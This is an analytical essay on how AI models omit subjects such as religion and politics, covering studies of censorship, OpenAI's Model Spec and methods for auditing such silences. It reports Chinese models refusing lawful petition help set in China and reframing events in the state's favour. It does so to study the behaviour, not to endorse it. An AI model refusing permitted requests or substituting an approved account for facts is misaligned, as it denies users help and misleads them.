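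Qiu and colleagues then tried to reconstruct what R1 would have written without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the expected answer. Words such as "government", "data" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. This comparison is less convincing because the most common missing words also included "comment", "objective", "dimension" and "improve", which a model might use when reviewing an essay. Some of the apparent suppression could therefore come from V3 assessing the reasoning instead of continuing it.

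### Current models

A September 2026 experiment shows most clearly how sharply these restrictions apply. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They changed only the names of the cities and the government, to set the same activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The table gives the share of English requests that the models explicitly refused.

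| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. In one pair of requests, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China, and pointed the user to official channels instead. A general tendency to avoid politics can't explain that difference, because both requests were for the same petition.

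The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests about organising than criticism. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 42% of requests that only criticised it. Political scientists had earlier found the same pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerated a good deal of complaint but suppressed posts that might help people organise. The models often refused criticism even though they could generally recognise it as harmless. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, three of the four correctly identified harmless criticism about 95% of the time.

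Developers in China might have blocked criticism as a precaution, or ordinary safety training might have led the models to refuse it too. Liu and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the pattern. The American models also refused more often when the activity was in China, although Chinese law doesn't explain their training. They may have learned that organising a petition in Beijing is dangerous for the organiser. If so, some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause.

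The form of the restriction changed with the language. About 23% of the Chinese models' answers in Chinese were deflections, such as referring the user to the authorities or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the restriction in Chinese, the language most of these models' users speak.

### From refusal to a different story

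Models can refuse less often without being controlled any less. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed politically sensitive images to nine small models that can interpret pictures, and also asked about some of the same subjects in text. They counted refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that promote the Chinese government's official account. One model described tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade, and another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

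Four of the nine were successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Yang and colleagues interpret this as censorship moving from a form users can see to one they can't. That may be right, but the newer models were also larger and wrote about four times as much, which gave them more chances to include an official phrase. They may also have recognised more of the pictures, and a model can't give the official version of what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 if it has no information about the event.

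The framing counts are also rough. Human raters often disagreed about whether an answer promoted the official account, and the AI judge caught only 44% of the answers that most raters flagged, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models wasn't statistically significant when the researchers treated each model as a single case, which is unsurprising with only two non-Chinese models.

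Yang and colleagues listed the facts that a faithful answer about each image should contain, and 85% of all answers omitted or misstated at least one. With Chinese prompts, the rate was 84% for Chinese models and 92% for the others, so counting missing facts would have made the non-Chinese models look more heavily censored. But most of the gaps were not censorship, because the prompt usually asked only for a description of the picture.

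Among answers that failed the factual check, 57% of the state-aligned ones invented or relabelled something in place of the missing facts, compared with 13% of the rest. Political censorship, at least in these models, often replaces the forbidden account with an approved one. The AllFaith answers have no obvious equivalent, except perhaps where they offer therapy in place of prayer.

### What OpenAI tells its models

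Companies also write their own rules for model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). The version of 27 October 2025 forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda, and its examples of steering include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier update, endorsed the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" unless the model would cause significant harm.

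On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the Spec tells models to present relevant context without taking a side. Its examples of context are laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives. Religion could count as a cultural perspective, but the list doesn't name it, even though religious belief is central to many people's views on euthanasia. Elsewhere the Spec asks models to describe religious traditions with respect and proper context, but that guidance doesn't cover when to raise one.

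The balance rule has a similar gap. Under it, models should describe significant views and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This works reasonably well for a debate about taxes, where the views are opposing answers to the same question. But when someone asks how to forgive a husband, there is no debate, and a model may not treat prayer as a "view" that needs balancing. Some developers might regard an unprompted suggestion to pray as steering, while others would regard its absence as selective omission, and the rule's wording could support both readings.

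*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that ambiguity in written specifications is common. Three leading models judged whether answers complied with the specifications and agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the principles differently. A rule against omission therefore doesn't guarantee that a person or an AI will notice when an answer leaves something out.

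Some of OpenAI's guidance may encourage secular advice without mentioning religion. Under the Spec, models should recommend a licensed professional where appropriate for legal, medical and financial questions. Its sample reply to a user who seems manic suggests a mental-health professional or "a trusted loved one". These suggestions are sensible, particularly in an emergency, but a model that learned from many such examples might also start recommending a therapist by default for marital trouble. The hypothesis about routine standards would explain this better than a ban on religion would.

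The Spec also covers restrictions set by companies that build services on OpenAI's models. These companies can give the model private instructions, which might include a list of subjects to avoid. The model may keep the instructions secret, but by default it mustn't follow them in a way that misleads the user. In one example, a business tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. Giving the distance in kilometres without that explanation counts as a violation.

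Under that rule, a chatbot told to avoid religion would have to tell a user who asked about prayer that it couldn't discuss the subject. The rule would help much less with a user who asked about grief, because she wouldn't have requested anything religious and the model could easily give secular advice without appearing to conflict with her question. However, the Spec separately tells ChatGPT not to let outside customisation introduce omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

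OpenAI has continued to revise its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still described the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. If OpenAI or Anthropic wanted its models to avoid religion, one might expect some trace of that in the Model Spec or Claude's constitution. Wingate and colleagues found the subject almost absent from both, but companies also have internal policies that outsiders can't read.

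### How a rule differs from a habit

A rule against named topics should produce a sharper boundary between answers and refusals than general caution, which should increase gradually as requests become more sensitive, whichever country they concern. For example, changing the city in a request about petitions switched Kimi from detailed help to a refusal. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes a related test that removes the political content from a request and checks whether the model becomes more willing to answer. That test is less decisive, because a model that is cautious about all politics would also become more willing.

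Fixed wording is a second sign of a rule. A filter that detects a forbidden subject can return the same message every time, as DeepSeek's did with "Content Exists Risk". Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the subject and start again, then erased the conversation. But a model can also learn a stock phrase from its example answers, and some rules work without a filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's political censorship carried over to other models trained on its answers, which suggests that at least some of the censorship was part of the model itself.

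Differences between languages and regions are the least reliable sign that a developer or government named topics to avoid, because models can also pick up these differences from their training text. A national rule should most affect answers about the country's own politics, and perhaps answers in its own language, and several of these studies found that pattern. But Noels and colleagues cite a study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The models had probably absorbed the effects of censorship from mainland websites. In Yang and colleagues' study, Chinese prompts also increased state-aligned framing in the two non-Chinese models, from 1.6% to 6.4%. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which tested 11 models in 16 languages, found that political neutrality shifts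 with the language of the prompt.

Religion shows few of these signs. ChatGPT handles tens of millions of religious requests a week, and the AllFaith responses that left religion out were ordinary advice rather than stock refusals. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a rule against discussing religion. A narrower rule, such as "don't bring up religion unless the user does", would fit much better and would produce almost the same behaviour as a learned habit of giving secular advice. But models from many companies rarely mentioned religion, so each company would have needed to adopt something like this rule and leave it out of its published guidance. A habit learned from similar training is a simpler explanation.

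## How can a silence be detected and traced to its cause?

Most of the evidence that religious omissions come from a learned habit comes from finished models, whose answers can't show how the habit began. To find the cause, an auditor first has to establish that a model mentions a subject less often than some stated baseline, then find the part of its training that caused the difference. Researchers have tried most of the necessary methods on countries, castes and political opinions, but the work on religion has mostly stopped at the first step.

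### Choosing the questions

Auditors should choose a subject and a set of questions before they see any answers. Anyone who reads a thousand answers first will notice something missing from them, and can then pick the questions that make the gap look widest. Wingate and colleagues kept the questions with the largest mismatch. They could instead have searched half of their 343 questions for patterns, such as whether models mention religion more often in answers about death than about marriage, and used the other half to test whether those patterns held.

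Auditors also have to decide what a better answer would look like. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure and often had to infer this from how the researchers took their measurements. For the question about forgiving an affair, auditors could write three or four acceptable answers in advance and decide, for example, whether one sentence that lists a priest among the people to talk to is enough. If team members disagree, they should find out before they have scored 4,000 answers.

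The audit should include control questions, where the subject doesn't belong, such as how to fix a dripping tap. Under AllFaith's scoring, a model that ended every reply with "you may also wish to pray" would get full marks. Control questions would expose such a model. They also show how often the scoring method reports mentions that aren't there.

It also helps to count how often the same answers mention other subjects, such as exercise, philosophy or a talk with your grandmother. If the model leaves these out too, the hypothesis about routine standards fits better than an explanation specific to religion.

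### Choosing a baseline

Each possible baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | What a low mention rate would show |
|---|---|
| Human expectations | People think the subject might come up more often than it does |
| Human-written answers | People who answer the same questions bring it up more often |
| The base model | The subject became rarer during post-training |
| Other developers' models | This model is unusual |
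| The same model when asked directly | The model can discuss the subject but doesn't volunteer it |

Human-written answers are more comparable to a model's answers than people's stated expectations are, since a person who says that religion "may" come up might not mention it in her own advice. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used human writing as a baseline for style. They gave models the first 500 words of existing texts to continue, then compared the results with the human continuations. They also compared the two parts of each human text. In English, the second parts were on average less conversational and more informational than the first. Without that check, they could have blamed the models for some of a shift that human authors also make.

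An audit of how often a model mentions religion should compare its answers with replies from more than one group of people. The rates of religious mentions on a general advice forum and a Christian one could easily differ from each other more than either differs from the model's rate. The auditor should report both forums' rates and explain which group the model ought to resemble.

Official statistics are a better baseline for some purposes than for others, even though they look objective. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of research on AI-written teaching cases, describes large-scale analyses in which the cases departed substantially from the real prevalence of diseases and often overrepresented stereotyped groups. The criticism of who the patients are is fair, but the mix of diseases is less clearly a fault, because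 a teacher may want students to see more rare illnesses than they would in a clinic. Similarly, the number of Muslims in a country's census doesn't determine how often advice about grief should mention prayer.

Other developers' models are the easiest baseline to obtain, but they are the worst at revealing a silence they share with the model being tested, as the research on "soft censorship" showed. Models share many tendencies. *StereoTales* (2026) examined stories by 23 models from ten providers and found that 25% of the harmful associations it identified appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries. These are stereotypes rather than omissions, but they show why agreement among models is weak evidence that an answer is complete.

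### Collecting the answers

A model chooses its words partly at random, so auditors should collect several answers to each question. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0, the model always takes the most likely next word and gives essentially the same answer each time, so a model that would suggest prayer in 30% of ordinary conversations might never suggest it in the test. At 1, the model picks each word according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the answers vary. An audit of what users see should use the settings users get, including any standing instructions. Milička and colleagues, for example, generated one set of texts with a leaked copy of ChatGPT's instructions.

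The wording of the questions should vary too, because it can affect how large a silence appears. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023), the study that Liu and colleagues criticised, used 955 prompts about a person's home country. The researchers created them by having ChatGPT reword a starting phrase, removing the irrelevant results by hand, and changing the subjects of the sentences ("you live in", "she lives in"). The models underpredicted some countries with every wording, but the extent varied, so a researcher who had used only one phrase could have reported quite a different figure.

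A length limit that cuts off the last paragraph of an answer can make a model look more silent than it is. Models often put referrals at the end of their advice, which is where GPT-5.4 suggested a "spiritual advisor" in the AllFaith example. Bhatia and colleagues collected five answers to each question and stopped each one at 256 tokens, which is probably long enough to reveal a model's opinion on immigration but may be too short to include a referral.

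### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

Nobody wants to read tens of thousands of answers, so most audits use a language model as the judge. The judge will miss some mentions and report others that don't exist. Let *s* be the share of real mentions that it catches and *f* the share of answers without a mention that it wrongly marks as having one. Then

observed rate = true rate × *s* + (1 − true rate) × *f*

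and rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a judge catches 90% of mentions of religion, wrongly reports one in 3% of the answers that have none, and reports one in 8.4% of answers overall, the true rate is (0.084 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 6.2%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 62 mention religion. The judge catches 56 of those and wrongly reports 28 of the other 938, for a total of 84. A third of the mentions it reports are therefore mistakes, even though it is right about 97% of the answers that have none.

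The correction depends heavily on the false reports, because a silent model gives so many answers that don't mention the subject, and any of them can be wrongly counted as a mention. The next table keeps the observed rate at 8.4% and the share of real mentions caught at 90%.

| Answers without a mention that the judge gets wrong | True mention rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 3% | 6.2% |
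| 5% | 4.0% |

People therefore have to check a large sample. If they read 100 answers that don't mention religion and find that the judge was wrong about three, the judge's real error rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. That range is too wide, because at the upper end false reports alone would account for every mention the judge reported. With 30 mistakes in 1,000 answers, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 4.3%, and the corrected mention rate is between about 4.8% and 7.3%. They also need a sample of real mentions to find out how many the judge misses.

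A single figure for agreement between judge and humans isn't enough to show that the judge can detect mentions of a rare subject. Bhatia and colleagues found 92% agreement, which was reassuring for sorting opinions into three types. But if 6% of answers mention religion, a judge that always reported "no mention" would agree with people 94% of the time.

The judge's error rates may also differ between models. A judge could be good at spotting "talk to your priest" in a list but worse at deciding whether a rambling answer about "something greater than ourselves" counts. If one model writes lists and the other rambles, the judge's mistakes could create an apparent difference between them or hide a real one. Auditors should therefore check the judge's decisions on a sample from each model separately.

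### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose a base model mentions religion in 30% of its answers to 150 questions, and the tuned model mentions it in 8%. The gap is 22 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are independent, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 150 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 150)

or about 8.5 points. The true gap then probably lies between 13.5 and 30.5 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it.

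Because both models answered the same 150 questions, the auditor can compare them question by question. The base model mentioned religion in 45 answers and the tuned model in 12. If both mentioned it on ten questions, then only the base model did on 35 and only the tuned model did on two. The gap is still 33 out of 150, or 22 points, but this comparison reduces the margin of error to about 7.1 points.

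Ten answers to each of 15 questions contain much less information than one answer to each of 150, because a model may mention religion nearly every time it is asked about a funeral and almost never when asked about a pay rise. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the 150 answers are worth about 27 independent ones. An auditor with a limited budget should usually write more questions before collecting more answers to each.

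### Unwilling or unable?

After confirming that the model omits a subject, the auditor can test whether it is able to discuss that subject at all. The simplest test is to repeat the question with progressively stronger hints. After asking it without a hint, the auditor might add "What else could help?", then "What might a religious person do?", and finally the name of a particular faith. If good religious advice appears at the first hint, the model has only a weak tendency to omit it. If the advice appears only when the auditor names the faith, the tendency is stronger. If it never appears, the model may have lost the ability or never had it, and the auditor should check whether the base model has the relevant knowledge.

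Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested gentle hints of this kind in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. A third of the requests were for a story from scratch. In the rest, they showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The first stories greatly overrepresented Hindus, and in three of the states the hints changed this little. In the fourth, Odisha, they produced more stories about tribal rituals but not many more about Muslims. The researchers note that a direct request for a story about a Muslim wedding would work, so GPT-4 Turbo seems to have been able to write such stories but needed an explicit request.

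Someone who knows the tradition should check the answers a model gives on request, since a fluent answer can still be wrong. Seth and colleagues searched government records and the web for the castes in the stories and could not find some of them. These apparently invented names were far more common for Odisha (18.2%) than for Uttar Pradesh (2.4%). The "tribal" stories from Odisha also seldom named a real tribe. A mention rate would still count these stories as an improvement.

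Tests of released models already suggest that their silence about mainstream Christianity is a habit, because their advice became much more Christian when users asked for it. The cause may be different for small faiths, but few researchers have tested models on those in this way.

### Following a model through its training

An outside auditor can trace the origin of a silence if the developer has released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The auditor asks the same questions of the base model, the model trained on example answers, and the model after preference tuning, and looks for the stage at which the answers stop.

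| Checkpoint | Mention rate | Odds of a mention |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 0.43 |
| After example answers | 11% | 0.12 |
| After preference tuning | 8% | 0.09 |

The example answers appear to account for 19 points of the 22-point drop in mentions, and preference tuning for the other three. Those three points could be chance, since the margin of error for that step is about 6.6 points with 150 questions. But each stage's share depends on the order of the stages, and percentage points understate the effect of a late one because few mentions are left to remove. If the last drop is real, preference tuning cut the odds of a mention by about 30%, and it might have removed many more points if it had come first.

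Bhatia and colleagues used this approach to study opinions. They measured the size of each change and its "drift time", the fraction of a training stage that passes before the model comes close to its highest or lowest level of a given opinion. They saved checkpoints every 500 steps for one set of example answers and every 100 for the other. Frequent checkpoints matter because much of the change came very early. An auditor who looked only at the end of the stage wouldn't know whether the model had changed at once or gradually.

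They also searched the training data for the source of the opinions. For each test question, they found related examples with software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, then classified the opinions in those examples. An auditor could do the same for religion. If only 7% of the example answers about marriage and grief mention religion, and the model mentions it 8% of the time, the auditor would mainly suspect the examples. This wouldn't prove that the examples were the cause, because the same figures could arise if the base model had rarely mentioned religion either.

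### Why base models are awkward to compare

The base model is the natural starting point for this comparison, but it continues text rather than answering questions as an assistant does. Given "How do I forgive my husband?", it might produce a thoughtful reply, an advertisement for a divorce lawyer, or a list of similar questions. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question to encourage base models to answer. Milička and colleagues had the reverse problem, because they wanted models to continue human texts. Their base models did this without instructions, but the tuned models tended to treat a text as a task and summarise or rate it, so they needed an instruction to continue writing.

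In both studies, the base and tuned models received different prompts as well as different training, so the prompts could explain part of the difference in their answers. A forum-style prompt might lead a base model to imitate people who talk about church, while one that looks like a medical leaflet would not. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing the base model with several prompt formats and reporting the range of results. They could also briefly train it to answer questions about cooking and arithmetic, so it learns the format without seeing personal advice. Even this training may not be neutral, because habits a model learns from one kind of question can spread to others.

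Newer base models have a further disadvantage, because their training text may contain the output of older chatbots. Milička and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for models such as Llama and Mistral, so they preferred OpenAI's older davinci-002. If a new base model seldom mentions religion, it may have learned this partly from post-trained assistants. An auditor who compared it with its own tuned version would then find only a small gap, and could wrongly conclude that post-training had nothing to do with the silence.

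Comparing two later checkpoints avoids most of these difficulties, because both can hold a conversation. This comparison can test whether preference tuning made a difference, but not whether the example answers did.

### Changing one thing at a time

Checkpoints show when a subject disappeared, but to find the cause, researchers have to train the model again and change only the suspected cause. For a pretraining filter, they would train one copy on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. They should train a third copy with the same amount of text removed at random, in case the model mentions religion less only because it was trained on less text overall. Results also vary by chance, so each version needs several training runs. If three runs with a filter gave mention rates of 7%, 8% and 10%, and three without it gave 8%, 9% and 11%, the filter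 would have no clear effect.

A test of whether raters cause a silence should vary both the raters and the answers they judge. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, switching to a judge with traditional values barely changed the model until the judge had more varied answers to choose from. A fuller experiment would train four copies of a model, one for each pairing of religious or secular raters with ordinary or deliberately varied answers. If only the copy trained with religious raters and varied answers mentioned religion more, then both the raters and the range of answers would matter. In that case, an experiment that changed only the raters and kept the ordinary answers would have found no effect, and researchers might have wrongly ruled out the raters as a cause.

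A successful repair also doesn't show what caused a silence. Adding a thousand example answers that mention clergy would probably make almost any model mention clergy more often, so the repair's success wouldn't show that a lack of such examples caused the silence.

These experiments are affordable on small models but expensive on large ones, and a result from a small model may not hold for one a hundred times its size. Only the developer can run them on a commercial model. Outsiders can still establish that a silence exists, test whether hints remove it, and compare successive versions of the model.

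### Looking for silences nobody has thought of

In the methods described so far, the auditor knows which subject to count. Nobody can write questions about every subject a model might omit, so some researchers start with a long list of possible subjects, or with no list.

Schwöbel and colleagues measured omissions without collecting any answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, which let them calculate how likely each of 127 countries was to follow a phrase such as "I live in". They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and compared each one with the country's share of the English speakers in all 127. A country counted as erased if its share of speakers was more than three times its probability. To measure the overall severity, they calculated one term for each erased country and added them up:

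erasure = Σ *p*<sub>true</sub> × log(*p*<sub>true</sub> / *p*<sub>model</sub>)

If a country has 8% of the English speakers and the model gives it a probability of 2%, the ratio is 4 and the country adds 0.08 × log 4, or about 0.11, to the measure. A country with 0.1% of the speakers and the same ratio adds only 0.0014. The measure depends on both how badly the model underpredicts a country and the country's share of English speakers.

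The ten models tested were all base models that are now old. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. All ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, while 105 of the 127 countries were not erased by any model. Model size made little difference.

The training text is the likely source of the erasure. Schwöbel and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX had an erasure score of 0.46 when they compared it with the numbers of English speakers, but only 0.08 when they compared it with how often each country appeared in its training text. The model had closely reproduced the text's imbalance. The researchers call this a correlation because they didn't retrain a model on more balanced text. They did greatly reduce the erasure in GPT-2 with a short period of fine-tuning, which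 raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 5%. A developer can therefore shrink a gap late in training even if it began much earlier.

The method has limitations. Models tend to give lower probabilities to names that they split into several tokens, such as "Uganda", and a lack of data on English speakers excluded much of central Africa. Liu and colleagues also question whether the method measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers who live in them. For religion, a phrase such as "My religion is" could show that a model underpredicts Sikhism, but not whether the model would suggest a priest to someone whose marriage is in trouble, because that suggestion could be worded in many ways and appear anywhere in the answer.

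Story prompts allow a looser search, since they leave the characters and their actions to the model. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund read generated stories in Swedish and English for *We Don't Talk About That* and found that models often treated dominant identities as the default. Stories may never name a default identity, so a low count for "Swedish" in Swedish stories could be a sign of dominance rather than erasure. Wingate and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Shieh and colleagues that documented omission, subordination and stereotyping in open-ended writing. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that study, applies the approach to nationality.

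Seth and colleagues used the Indian census as their baseline. One wedding story can't show whether Muslims are underrepresented, so they generated 100 stories for each combination of prompt, ritual and state. If the stories matched India's population, about 14 in every 100 would depict Muslims. The researchers found so few that they suspect a "winner-take-all" effect, in which the majority group in the training text almost completely dominates the output. They argue that a shortage of text can't be the explanation, because the web contains plenty of writing about Indian Muslims.

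This result and the finding that GPT-NeoX copied its training text faithfully could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Schwöbel and colleagues examined all the probabilities in base models, while Seth and colleagues examined finished text from a tuned one. Many text-generation methods ignore unlikely words, which makes the text more lopsided than the probabilities behind it, and preference tuning can concentrate the output further. Seth and colleagues tested only one model and couldn't inspect its training data, so they can't tell whether the generation method or the tuning made the stories lopsided, or whether the data was already as lopsided.

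One of their results shows that a high count can mislead. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about marriages between castes far more often than they occur in India. The researchers suggest this happened because the model picked the bride's and groom's castes independently, not because it had a progressive outlook. If three groups made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, random pairing would produce mixed marriages 62% of the time. The observed rates were largely consistent with random pairing, so the model may not have accounted for how rare such marriages are.

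Seth and colleagues also compared the words in different sets of stories, using a statistical method that finds words unusually common in one set and allows for how rare they are overall. An auditor could use the same method to search for unknown silences in advice. They would collect human and model answers to the same questions and list the words that people use much more than the model does. The list might include "pray" and "pastor", but also words nobody had thought to look for, such as "mum", "dog" or "whisky". Some words on a long list will be flukes, so the auditor should then test each candidate on new questions.

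The most ambitious approach is to look inside the models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a second network to break these into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable subject such as churches or tax law. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, showing which features they share. An auditor could run a base model and its tuned version on the same personal questions and look for features active in the first but not in the second. In principle, this could reveal a missing subject that no one had thought to count.

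Crosscoders can make a feature that both models share look unique to one. People or other models label the features by looking at examples, and the labels can be wrong. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outsiders who study commercial models can't use it.

A subject can be active inside a model and still not reach the answer, as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on some sensitive topics showed. A model might represent a question about forgiveness as related to religion, yet recommend a therapist without mentioning religion. Comparing features would then show religion in both the base and tuned models, so the auditor would still need to count mentions in the answers to discover the silence.

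## When should a model raise a perspective the user did not ask for?

An audit can show that a model rarely mentions religion, but not whether it should mention it more often. The case for raising religion is fairly good when a user asks for help with a loss, but poor when they ask for a fact. It also depends on what the model would say, since mentioning religion as a possible source of support is very different from assuming that the user believes in God.

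### The case for raising it

Wingate and colleagues write that secularism "is not necessarily neutrality". Most answers about grief recommend something, and a model that regularly suggests a therapist but never a rabbi favours one over the other, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. The sociologist Christopher Helland, quoted in Brown (2026), *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, goes further, saying that "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI".

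The argument that no answer is neutral removes one defence of silence, but it doesn't show that speaking up is better, because an answer that mentions a rabbi isn't neutral either. A lot of secular advice is also neutral in the modest sense that people of any religion or none can use it. For example, an atheist and a Catholic can both write a letter they never send, but the atheist is unlikely to go to confession.

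A more practical argument is that religious communities offer grieving people useful things, such as mourning rituals, regular company and neighbours who bring food. The people most likely to benefit from hearing this are those who drifted away years ago and those trying to help somebody else, since regular churchgoers already know it. In the interview with Sinai and Synapses, Wingate gives the example of a user struggling to comfort a colleague whose son has died. If the colleague is Jewish, suggesting that the user find out how her community mourns could prevent a clumsy mistake, and the user wouldn't have to hold any religious belief to follow the suggestion.

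Wingate also argues from loneliness. He worries that chatbots lead people to talk to chatbots more, and he would like a model to send a grieving user to other people, including a religious community. But a bereavement group or a choir could also provide company, so this argument supports naming communities in general. It doesn't support an answer that suggests only private prayer, even though such an answer would get full marks on AllFaith.

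He fears more broadly that religion will gradually disappear from online discussion if models mention it only on request. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and Evangelicals Now and others report that ChatGPT receives 70 million religious requests each week, which suggests that plenty of people still bring it up. If a model's silence on a subject becomes influential because it is repeated across hundreds of millions of conversations, its unrequested suggestions would too.

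### The case against

Many people don't want religious suggestions when they have asked for practical help. An atheist whose mother has just died may find a suggestion of prayer insensitive. One such suggestion is a small annoyance, but if it came at the end of every personal answer, it would start to feel like an effort to promote religion.

The risk is greater for people whom a religious community has harmed. Suppose the woman who asks how to forgive her husband's affair has already seen her pastor, who told her that a good wife forgives and stays. Her question is short, so she leaves this out. Advice to talk to her pastor would send her back to the person who made things worse, and a model can't rule this out from her question alone. But "talk to your family" carries the same risk, and models suggest that freely. The risk seems a good reason to present a congregation as one option among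 several, and never as an obligation, but not a reason to avoid mentioning one altogether.

According to DZ Kalman, who interviewed Wingate, Silicon Valley may reason that the safest way for a model to avoid favouring any faith is to let them all "cancel out" and wait for the user to name one. This leaves the choice with users, and the number of religious requests shows that many people make it, but they can only ask for a perspective they have thought of.

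It is also hard to decide how many perspectives to include. Wingate guesses that AI companies hear similar requests for better representation on behalf of Portugal, Coca-Cola and cryptocurrency. Most of these are irrelevant to someone who is grieving, but exercise, philosophy and a grandmother's advice may all be relevant, and an answer that included everything relevant would be too long to be useful.

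Nobody has shown that mentioning religion makes advice better, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*, published by the Pagan news outlet The Wild Hunt, points out that AllFaith measured what people expected to hear, not whether hearing it helped them. To test this properly, researchers would give grieving users answers that were identical except that some included a sentence about religious support, then ask the users some weeks later what they did and how they were.

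The Wild Hunt's article also questions whether people should take ethical questions to AI at all. Wingate doesn't ask chatbots for life advice, but he admits that this may be a luxury for someone with a loving family and a supportive church. Kalman compares better religious answers to a safe injection site, where ideally nobody would come but those who do should be safer. That seems right, within limits, because people already ask these questions. An answer that refers them to another person is consistent with both views.

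### Grief and the age of the universe

The hardest case in AllFaith is the question "How old is the universe?" The benchmark counted an answer of 13.8 billion years as an omission. Wingate and colleagues note that the answer left out young-earth and old-earth creationism, and they argue that many users bring their faith to questions about the universe's origins.

When someone asks about grief, they want to know what might help, and a model can mention a chaplain without taking a position on whether God exists. But a user who asks for the age of the universe wants a number. Adding that some believers put it at several thousand years would be true, but it would make the answer worse because it would look like a rival estimate. A child doing homework might conclude that the measurements were in serious doubt.

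The benchmark's rules support leaving religion out here. When Wingate and colleagues filtered real conversations for suitable questions, they told the model to discard any that were mainly factual or scientific. The question about the universe may instead have come from one of the religious contributors, whose questions didn't go through that filter.

People still gave the question a high expectation score, perhaps because a conversation between friends about the universe can easily turn to God. That is a good reason for a model to discuss creation once the user brings it up, but not to raise it when the user has only asked for a number.

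Other questions fall in between. Wingate and colleagues want models to distinguish when religion is "relevant, optional, or inappropriate", and two more of their questions illustrate the difference. There are no measurements to answer "What happens after we die?", and religions supply many of the best-known answers, so a response that left them out would be incomplete. Religion is closer to optional for "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" Religions teach a lot about lying, but a model could give honest and useful advice without mentioning them.

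### Is expectation the right standard?

The AllFaith survey measured only people's expectations, so it can't show how many would welcome a religious suggestion from a chatbot. People can expect something without wanting it, as a car buyer may expect the dealer to bring up the extended warranty but hope he won't.

Relying on surveyed expectations also favours large groups. In a random sample of 1,125 Americans, a faith with 1% of the population would have about 11 members. Each person rated ten questions, so those 11 would give about 110 ratings across 343 questions, or about one rating for every three questions. A survey that measures what Americans in general expect could therefore tell us almost nothing about the expectations of a small group such as Sikhs.

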